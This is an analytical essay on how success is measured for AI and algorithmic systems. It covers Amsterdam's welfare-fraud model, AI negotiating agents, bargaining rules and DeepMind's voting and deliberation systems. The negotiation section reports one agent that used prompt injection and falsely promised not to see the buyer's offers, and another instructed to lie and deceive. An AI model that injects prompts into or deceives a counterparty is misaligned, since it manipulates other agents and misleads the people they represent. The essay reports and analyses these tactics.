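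The false positive share has its own drawback, because equalizing it can still leave people who did not need investigating more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this test did need investigating. If the non-Dutch false positive share had fallen to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a similar Dutch applicant.

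### Removing the bias, and its return

The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. This version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave non-Western people less weight and Western people more, and it did the reverse among those who had not. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same, and in internal tests the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

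The correction made other measures worse. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected from the incompatibility results. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

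In mid-2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it is harder to explain why the bias changed direction.

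Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred. This applies to any pilot like Smart Check. Judging Smart Check after the fact required investigators to look into the affairs of real applicants, some of them without cause.

### The decision to stop

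Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a different account, in which the pilot had "positive results" on the chosen measures and the concerns of the elected city council led to its end. This is hard to reconcile with Groot Wassink's explanation or with the figures that the city gave Lighthouse Reports. Both accounts agree that politicians made the decision.

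The city then went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that this was also a choice, but nobody had to defend it. He has a point, since Groot Wassink compared the model with an ideal of no bias, while Berkers compared it with the caseworkers. Still, the pilot gave little reason to think that Smart Check would have done better than the caseworkers.

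### Whether the Participation Council rejected the criterion or the project

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare, had objected much earlier. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. The council persuaded them to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway, since the council had no power to stop the project.

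The council sent this letter two months before the city found bias in the first version, so it cannot have been reacting to that finding. Its members did care about the city's criterion. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for their opposition. When journalists asked her about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always complained about that too.

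But equal error rates would probably not have satisfied the council. Its argument about the 3% depends on how common fraud is among applicants, which no improvement to the model could change. Some members might have accepted Smart Check if fraud had been ten times as common. The city could reply that it was looking for serious mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already sending people for investigation. Even so, the council was asking whether the city should score every applicant at all, and using a fairness test presupposes that it should.

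Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council as a whole would never have supported Smart Check, and blamed "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He was probably right about the council, but his explanation seems unfair. The Dutch government had recently resigned after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved an algorithm. People who depend on welfare could calmly conclude that they had little to gain from another such system and a lot to lose.

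Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with different problems, including the constant demand for paperwork and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. That would also involve scoring residents, so he objected at least partly to the purpose of Smart Check. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Critics who compared Smart Check with other uses of that money would have considered it a poor result even if its wrong flags had been distributed perfectly evenly.

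The council got the outcome it had asked for when the pilot ended, but Groot Wassink's stated reason was the bias in the results, not the council's objection in principle. Two months later the city abolished the council. In the official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), the city cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly, and did not mention Smart Check. It promised a new system and said it would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients in the meantime.

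## AI agents that negotiate: price, joint gain and satisfaction as rival measures of winning

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but could not stop it. A buyer or a seller has more power, because either can refuse a deal. A completed deal can therefore look like a success for both, even if one of them agreed to poor terms without knowing it. The seller would still have liked a higher price and the buyer a lower one. Poor terms are easy to miss when an AI agent negotiates, because the buyer or seller it represents may see only the final deal.

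### How to measure a deal

In a negotiation exercise about a used chair, the seller can return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer can get a similar one from a shop for $120. Any price in between leaves both better off than having no deal, which is the natural baseline for measuring the result.

*Value claimed* is one side's gain over that baseline. At a price of $100, the seller claims $60 and the buyer $20. *Value created*, or joint value, is the sum of the two gains, which is $80 at any price in the range. Researchers call a negotiation like this *distributive* because the two sides can only divide a fixed total. A negotiation over several issues can be *integrative*, meaning that the sides can also enlarge the total. For example, a landlord who mainly wants a long lease and a tenant who mainly wants to move in early can both gain if each gives way on what matters less to them.

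Researchers also record whether the two sides reached a deal and how they felt afterwards. *Subjective value* is a negotiator's own view of the negotiation, including the terms, the process, their own conduct and the relationship with the other side. In 2006, Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published a standard questionnaire to measure it.

### The MIT-led competition

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) used the chair exercise in an international competition for AI negotiators. Entrants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over the chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent faced every other agent in each exercise,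 and the totals imply that each pair met twice, probably once in each role.

These numbers come from the second version of the paper, which counts 180,098 negotiations. The first version counted about 120,000 because it left out the preliminary round. The organisers judged the agents on four criteria: value claimed, value created, the other side's subjective value, and the number of turns needed to reach agreement.

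Vaccaro and colleagues print sample negotiations in which agents with very different instructions try to sell the chair.

| Selling agent | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | $126, with a small cushion | $86, less the cushion | −$6, plus the cushion |
| Inject+Voss | $120 | $80 | $0 |
| NegoMate | $100 | $60 | $20 |
| Mr. Nice Guy | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| The Art of the Deal | no deal | $0 | $0 |

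The Art of the Deal had instructions to lie, deceive and win at all costs. It refused to go below $140, so the buyer left for the shop. Inject+Voss used *prompt injection*, text that tricks a language model into acting against its instructions. Inject+Voss asked the buyer to list its offers, including its best and final one, and falsely promised not to see them. The buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted $120.

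Therapist 2.0, whose instructions put rapport first, got the highest price. The buying agent called the price "a great compromise", although it was $6 more than the shop charged for a similar chair. The person it was buying for might disagree if they wanted a cheap chair.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

To find out which styles worked, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pressing the agent's own needs). An agent could score high on both, as Therapist 2.0 did. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions and mostly agreed with its scores.

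The table shows how an agent's own average result changed with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance, first over all negotiations and then over only those that ended in a deal.

| | Warmth, all | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | no clear effect | +28 points |
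| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect | no clear effect |

In the contract exercises, warm agents earned more points on average across all negotiations, but fewer in those that ended in a deal. They conceded more but reached agreement more often, and between 31% and 37% of final-round negotiations ended without a deal. Suppose a cold agent reaches a rental deal 60% of the time and earns 2,900 points from each, while a warm agent reaches one 70% of the time and earns 2,700. If no deal earns nothing, the warm agent averages 1,890 points per negotiation and the cold one 1,740, although a principal who compared only the points from signed contracts would pick the cold agent.

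Warm agents also created more value across all negotiations, but the difference disappeared when only completed deals were counted. They created more value because they reached agreement more often, not because they found better terms. Dominant agents took slightly longer to finish, which counted against them on the organisers' fourth criterion.

Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% of the variation in points between negotiations. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. Entrants do not seem to have trusted warmth, since those who competed in both rounds tended to make their agents less warm and more dominant for the final, after seeing their first results.

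Subjective value needs the most caution because the opposing AI agents gave the ratings. To test whether a model could stand in for a person, the researchers had one take the place of human negotiators in 228 earlier cases and guess their ratings. The guesses had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The ratings also depended overwhelmingly on whether there was a deal. Among completed deals in the final round, they varied by only about 0.2 points around an average near 5.7, but by well over a point when failed negotiations were included. Subjective value therefore added little information about how agents treated each other beyond the deal rate.

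### Would another formula have changed the winner?

NegoMate was the overall winner, according to MIT's Sloan School of Management. Its instructions made it write a long private analysis before bargaining, covering its own aims, the other side's likely priorities and the point at which it would walk away. It came first in points earned, second in the other side's satisfaction and third in value created.

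Vaccaro and colleagues say the rankings balanced value claimed against the other side's subjective value, but they don't appear to give the weights. MIT Sloan credits the winner, NegoMate, with the best outcomes "across all performance indicators", which is true only when the indicators are combined in some way. NegoMate would not have won a prize for subjective value alone or for value created alone. But it was so close to the top on all three measures that it would probably have won under most reasonable weights.

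The formula affected Inject+Voss's ranking much more. The agent came second in value claimed but in the bottom 12% on subjective value, which pulled it far down the overall ranking. If the organisers had counted only money, they would have honoured an agent that lied about what it could see. Its principal might have been pleased with the result, but might have felt differently once the buyer's principal read the transcript and discovered the lie.

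The trick would probably fail against a person, and perhaps against models stronger than GPT-4o-mini. But an overseer who rewarded a selling agent only for its prices would reward the trick wherever it worked.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested negotiating agents on real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, ran a market among 69 employee volunteers in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

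The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods in person. Participants gave their opinions of all four results before they learned which was real.

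Claude agents negotiated both sides of every deal, and the stronger model got the better price. Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable compared with the median price of $12. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one mixed market, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent got $65 for the same bike from the same buyer.

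The participants barely noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the bundle of things they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

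### A missed loss, or a different criterion

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent got objectively worse outcomes and didn't notice. On this reading, the 11 made a factual mistake. The seller whose bike went for $38 could not tell that a better agent would have sold it for $65, and had no reason to call the price unfair. If agents like these spread, people with weaker ones could lose a little on every transaction and still be satisfied.

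The other reading is that the employees did not judge success by price. Anthropic's interviews give this some support. One employee, Mark, wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so a low sale price might have suited him. Another, Brian, told his agent to lowball. The bundles also contained different things, and price is a poor measure of what some of them were worth. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another arranged for an employee to spend a free day with a colleague's dog.

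The sums were also small. In the real market, the 186 deals among 69 people averaged about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases per person. At that rate, the price gap comes to roughly $14 each, and someone could sensibly give up $14 to get a book they had been meaning to read.

The second reading seems stronger for the rankings, since people saw the results of all four markets before ranking them. The first is more plausible for the fairness ratings, which concerned one deal at a time. But the evidence for either is weak. A split of 17 to 11 is consistent with about 42% to 76% of such people preferring the Opus bundle. The fairness averages may also hide Opus's advantage. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Opus's advantage in selling would push the average one way and its advantage in buying would push it back.

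Some further data would help to separate the readings:

- Anthropic could show each of the 11 what the same items fetched under Opus and ask them to rank the bundles again. Those who switched had missed a loss. Those who did not were judging by something else.
- The interviews recorded asking prices and minimum prices. Anthropic could work out how far each person's sales exceeded their own minimums, and check whether the 11 really did worse by that standard.
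- In a second market, people could see both agents' records and choose between them, with Opus costing a few dollars more. Their choices would show how much a better price was worth to them.

Anthropic supplied both agents, so it can't count a higher price as a success for all its users. The buyer paid the extra $27 that Opus got for the bike. Each principal can judge their own agent by price. Anthropic could instead count completed deals or joint value, but neither measure shows how the money was divided.

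### Four rules for dividing a gain

Economists have proposed rules for judging a deal from both sides at once. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each score possible contracts by how much they gain over having no contract, so no deal is (0, 0). The best contract for the landlord is worth (100, 0), with the landlord's gain first, and the best for the tenant is worth (0, 50). By mixing terms they can reach any point on the straight line between the two, where

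landlord's gain + 2 × tenant's gain = 100.

| Rule | Which deal it selects | Landlord | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | the largest product of the two gains | 50 | 25 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | the same share of each side's best possible gain | 50 | 25 |
| Equal gain | the largest gains that are equal | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Largest sum | the largest total | 100 | 0 |

For Nash's rule, call the landlord's gain x. The tenant then gets 50 − x/2, and the product is 50x − x²/2, which is largest when x is 50. John Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that satisfies four assumptions:

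- No other available deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the units in which one side scores its gains does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the rule did not select does not change the deal.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's last assumption in 1975. Suppose a new law rules out every contract worth more than 50 to the landlord. Nash's rule still selects the deal of (50, 25), because it is still available. But the landlord now gets the most they could get, while the tenant gets only half of their best possible gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves the deal to (33.3, 33.3), where each side gets two-thirds of its best possible gain. They replaced Nash's last assumption with the requirement that if one side could get more than before, whatever the other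 side gets, it should not end up with less. Nash's rule can break this requirement.

The equal-gain rule and the largest-sum rule both drop the assumption that rescaling one party's scores should not affect which contract is chosen. Unlike the other two rules, they need a point of gain to mean the same for the landlord as for the tenant. Suppose the tenant multiplies all their scores by four, so that their best contract is worth 200 instead of 50. The equal-gain and largest-sum rules may then choose a different contract, even though the contracts themselves have not changed.

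| Rule | Deal in the new scores | The same deal in the old scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, and Kalai and Smorodinsky | (50, 100) | (50, 25) |
| Equal gain | (66.7, 66.7) | (66.7, 16.7) |
| Largest sum | (0, 200) | (0, 50) |

Under the largest-sum rule, a change of units moves the whole gain from the landlord to the tenant. Anyone who uses that rule therefore has to defend the units, much as Boston's officials would have had to defend their weights for buses and sleep. The equal-gain rule also assumes that equality matters more than the total. Its deal, at (33.3, 33.3), produces 66.7 points, compared with 75 under Nash's rule and 100 under the largest-sum rule.

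The MIT-led competition assumed, with little discussion, that the two sides' points were comparable. It measured value created by adding the two sides' points together, which amounts to the largest-sum rule. If the organisers had written the tenant's scores on a scale four times as large, a different agent might have come top on that measure. Project Deal used dollars, which look easier to compare, but $10 may matter more to one person than to another. The largest-sum rule gives no way to choose a price for the chair, because the gains add up to $80 whatever the buyer pays. If a dollar counts the same at every price, the other three rules all give a price of $80, which Mr. Nice Guy accepted.

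A seller who wanted as much money as possible would have little reason to be pleased with Mr. Nice Guy for following Nash. A neutral judge might recommend these rules, but each agent works for one side. The two sides could agree in advance on a rule for scoring the result, but they would probably want different ones. In the original example, the landlord does best under the largest-sum rule and the tenant does best under the equal-gain rule.

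The tenant and landlord would also have reasons to misreport their gains. If the tenant reports half their true scores, the equal-gain rule gives each side a reported gain of 20, but the tenant really gains 40 instead of the 33.3 they would get by reporting truthfully. Halving the scores doesn't change the outcome under Nash's rule. But a tenant who convinced the landlord that they had another good flat to go to would still get better terms, because that changes the no-deal point.

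### People outside the deal

All these rules count only the gains of the people who make the deal. Suppose the landlord and tenant agree on (50, 25) because the contract lets the tenant give drum lessons at home, and a neighbour loses 90 on the same scale. Both agents succeed by every measure in the MIT-led competition. The contract is a Pareto improvement for the landlord and tenant, but not when the neighbour is included, and the three together lose 15.

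If the neighbour's loss were only 30 and the points were dollars, the landlord and tenant could pay the neighbour $30 and still share $45. The largest-sum rule would approve the lessons even if the neighbour received nothing. A rule that required the neighbour's consent would probably make the landlord and tenant pay, and might let the neighbour hold out for more than $30. Neither agent has a reason to raise the matter unless its principal cares about the neighbour or the law requires it.

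Not everyone who loses by a deal should have a say in it. When the buyer pays $100 for the used chair, the shop loses a $120 sale, yet few people would think the shop should have a say, while most would think the neighbour should. The bargaining rules can't explain this difference, because whoever applies them must first decide whose gains and losses to count.

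## Using votes as the measure of success

Unlike rules for dividing a gain, a vote doesn't require anyone to measure how much each side gains, because each person picks the outcome they prefer and the rule counts the votes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used votes to train an AI system without choosing a success criterion for it themselves. The system, built at DeepMind, designed a rule for sharing money, and it succeeded if the people who lived under the rule voted for it.

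### The investment game

Four players receive coins in every round. The head player always gets 10, and the three tail players all get the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the four.

If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who contributes one coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, because the coin becomes 1.6 coins and four players share them. Each player then does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best if everyone contributes everything.

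The AI's rule had three main rivals, each modelled on a position in political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same share. The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times whatever a player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so giving 2 of 2 coins earns more than giving 4 of 10. Suppose the head player contributes 4 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes 2 of 2. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16.

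| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, this head player would have done better to keep the 4 coins. Contributing all 10 would have been even worse, because each player would have received 6.4. In the experiments, head players never learned to contribute more under this rule, so there was less for everyone to share.

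### How the AI learned to win votes

Koster and colleagues could not afford to have people vote on every rule the AI tried, so they trained it mostly on simulated voters.

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot games, and trained neural networks to imitate how those people contributed.
2. They gave these virtual players a way of voting. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment, the coins they received each round.
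3. Another network divided the fund in simulated games. Reinforcement learning adjusted it 10,000 times to win more virtual votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the rival rules.
4. They tested the result on new people, used the new data to improve the virtual players, and repeated the process.

The voting formula in the second step gave the AI a reason to favour the poor. If a and b are a player's total payouts under rules A and B, each divided by the player's endowment, then

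chance of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b))).

When two rules are otherwise equal, one extra coin over the whole game raises the chance that a player votes for the rule that pays it. The chance rises from 50% to 67% for a player who gets 2 coins a round, but only to 53% for a player who gets 10. The AI could therefore win more votes per coin by paying tail players, and there were three times as many of them.

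### What people voted for

The three main experiments had 4,776 participants. In the voting experiments, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and then everyone voted for the rule they would rather play under again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share who chose the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
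| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 55% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 736 | 57% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were more reluctant than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they did too little to reward tail players who gave generously from small endowments.

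The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins, so the head player who gave 4 out of 10 would have received almost nothing. Koster and colleagues say the rule helped players who started with less at the expense of those who started with more. Under the libertarian rule, a head player could turn 10 coins into 16 every round.

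The result against the liberal egalitarian rule is weaker than it appears in the table. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes when endowments were equal and 54.5% when they were moderately unequal. It won 47.4% in the most unequal groups, where players had the most to disagree about. That share is not reliably different from a tie, so the AI had no clear advantage in those groups.

The rule trained on self-interested virtual players paid mainly the tail players, who had three of the four votes. It lost anyway, because head players soon stopped contributing, which hurt the tail players too. Being able to withhold coins protected head players better than their single vote could have. Many minorities have no such power. The older patients at the clinic, for example, could stop coming, but that would hardly hurt the patients who liked the new hours.

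### Who could vote, and on what

These votes are good evidence of what the players preferred, since they had tried both rules and had money at stake. But the result also depended on who was in each group. If groups had contained three head players and one tail player, the same training would probably have produced a rule more favourable to head players. The polls on New York's toll also depended on who was asked, with city voters in favour of keeping it and state voters leaning towards ending it.

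The researchers also chose the options, so players could vote on how to divide the fund but could not vote to make the endowments equal, which many tail players might have preferred to any of the rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, HCMD-zero, that doesn't need researchers to pick rival rules for training. It starts with a random rule, has people vote between two games played under it, and trains a new rule on those votes. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rivals that people had designed. The researchers still chose the game and the players.

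A vote also doesn't record how much anyone loses. A rule that gives three players one more coin each and costs the fourth player 20 coins can win by three votes to one. In the experiment, the losing side had some protection, because a lottery decided which rule each group played again. If three of the four voted for one rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing it and a 25% chance of playing the other. The lottery also removed any reason to vote insincerely. But Koster and colleagues judged success by the total share of votes, which counts a large loss the same as a small one.

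The researchers accept that their method could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". They reply that the danger is smaller in this game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest changing the AI's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. The argument about numbers is reasonable for income, but it doesn't apply to disabled bus passengers, who are a disadvantaged minority. Changing the objective would help them, but someone must decide how strong the protection should be, and a majority vote on that question would let the majority set the limits on its own power.

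Saetra (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls the method essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues partly concede this, writing that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. They also warn that people who know their votes will train a system might try to manipulate it. Koster and colleagues had presented the method as a way to research policies, not to govern.

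Some of the same researchers have since used a different criterion. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* describes a system that learned to allocate a shared resource to maximise the players' total return rather than their votes. That 2024 experiment produced roughly equal gains for the players, but a system with this objective could in principle produce a very unequal division if that raised the total.

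### When majorities run in a circle

Even with a fixed electorate and a fixed list of options, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy have to divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each votes for whichever division gives them more.

| Division | Ada | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Z | 0 | 45 | 55 |

Y beats X because Ada and Cy get more. Z beats Y because Bo and Cy get more. But X beats Z because Ada and Bo get more. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result, because the division that enters last always wins. If the group votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, Z wins. If it starts with Y against Z, X wins, and if it starts with X against Z, Y wins.

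Adding more options would not help. In any division of the coins, somebody has at least one, and the other two can vote to take that person's coins and share them. An equal split loses to (50, 50, 0), for example.

The AI's rule could not exploit this kind of cycle so easily, because it had to treat players with the same endowments and contributions alike. It couldn't offer Ada and Cy a deal that left out Bo if all three were tail players who had contributed the same. Still, beating five other rules doesn't show that a rule would beat every possible rule, since the liberal egalitarian rule had also won its tournament before the AI found one that beat it.

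### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no method of combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns any method that takes the rankings of two or more voters over three or more options and produces a ranking for the group. Arrow's conditions are that:

- the method works whatever rankings the voters have;
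- the group's ranking covers all the options and never runs in a circle;
- if every voter prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on what they think of a third;
- no single voter always gets their way, whatever the others want.

No method can meet all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options breaks the second, as Ada, Bo and Cy found. Other methods avoid the circle by breaking a different condition, usually the one about third options.

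Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that majority preferences always form a cycle. Suppose New York's voters were choosing between tolls of $6, $9 and $12, and each voter liked a toll less the further it was from their favourite, in either direction. The middle voter's favourite would then beat or tie with each of the others in a majority vote. The theorem also doesn't prove that voting is pointless or that all voting methods are equally bad. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition except that it may produce a tie, so the theorem is no objection to any single vote in the investment game.

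The theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings. A method that used the strength of people's preferences, for example by adding up everyone's gains, could avoid the theorem's result. But then somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's, as with the landlord's points and the tenant's.

### The Habermas Machine

Ada, Bo and Cy have only 100 coins to divide, so one can gain only if another loses. People who disagree about a policy may be able to write a new proposal that more of them accept. The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind system, attempts this with written statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

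1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predictions as votes. It uses the Schulze method, which can find a winner even if majorities run in a circle, at the price of Arrow's condition about third options.
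4. The system repeats this to produce several winning drafts. The participants rank them and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
5. The system writes new drafts in the light of the criticisms, and the participants rank those.

The researchers trained both models on earlier participants' ratings and rankings, aiming for statements that groups would endorse. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

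The researchers compared the system with people by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and promising that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

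The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so a 56% share is only a modest win. The result also comes from an older AI system, which used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues found that this specially trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro given only written instructions, but newer models have long since replaced both.

### Less division, and movement towards the majority

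Before and after the discussions, participants said whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured agreement within a group as the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

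Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. In 75 further groups, participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement did not rise. Opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a good mediator, human or machine, can reduce division.

The system represented minority opinions fairly in its statements. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's views tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore gain weight in the statement while losing supporters in the group.

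Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The result of a vote on asylum might therefore have depended on whether the organisers held it before or after the discussion.

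### Agreeing on a text

People may endorse a statement because it leaves out what divides them. Boston's School Committee voted unanimously for a set of goals, and thousands of people then objected to the schedule that best met those goals. Five parents could endorse a paragraph supporting fair start times without agreeing on which school should open at 7:15.

Tessler and colleagues reply that participants may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement", which can then inform later proposals. Such an account is useful, but endorsing it shows approval of the summary, not of any policy. The eight-point rise is better evidence of real agreement because it comes from questions about the policies themselves. Those questions were still very general, and two people who both want fewer prisoners can disagree about whom to release.

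The players in the investment game had experienced each rule before they voted, so their votes judged results they had already seen. Endorsing a statement is closer to approving a decision before seeing its results, and nobody in the Habermas Machine experiments had to live with a decision based on a statement they endorsed. Researchers could test whether endorsement predicts satisfaction by letting groups use the system to decide how to spend a real budget, then asking the same people a year later how satisfied they are with the outcome.

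Tessler, Evans and colleagues have since acknowledged some of these limits in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They point out that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if those people don't trust each other. The participants in the original study never spoke to one another, so they had little chance to build that trust. The follow-up also warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

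Other critics object to agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation, including equal voice and reasoned argument, instead of by users' satisfaction. That standard would penalise a bland statement that everyone liked. But someone other than the participants would then decide what good deliberation was, and the participants might prefer the bland statement.

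### Larger groups and predicted votes

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. Residents could check the statements at every stage, which would be much easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

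The stages could also distort the result. If each one followed its majority, a view could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight than that in small groups, but the team has not yet shown that it would do so through several stages. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* also cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which language models' summaries systematically underrepresented minority views.

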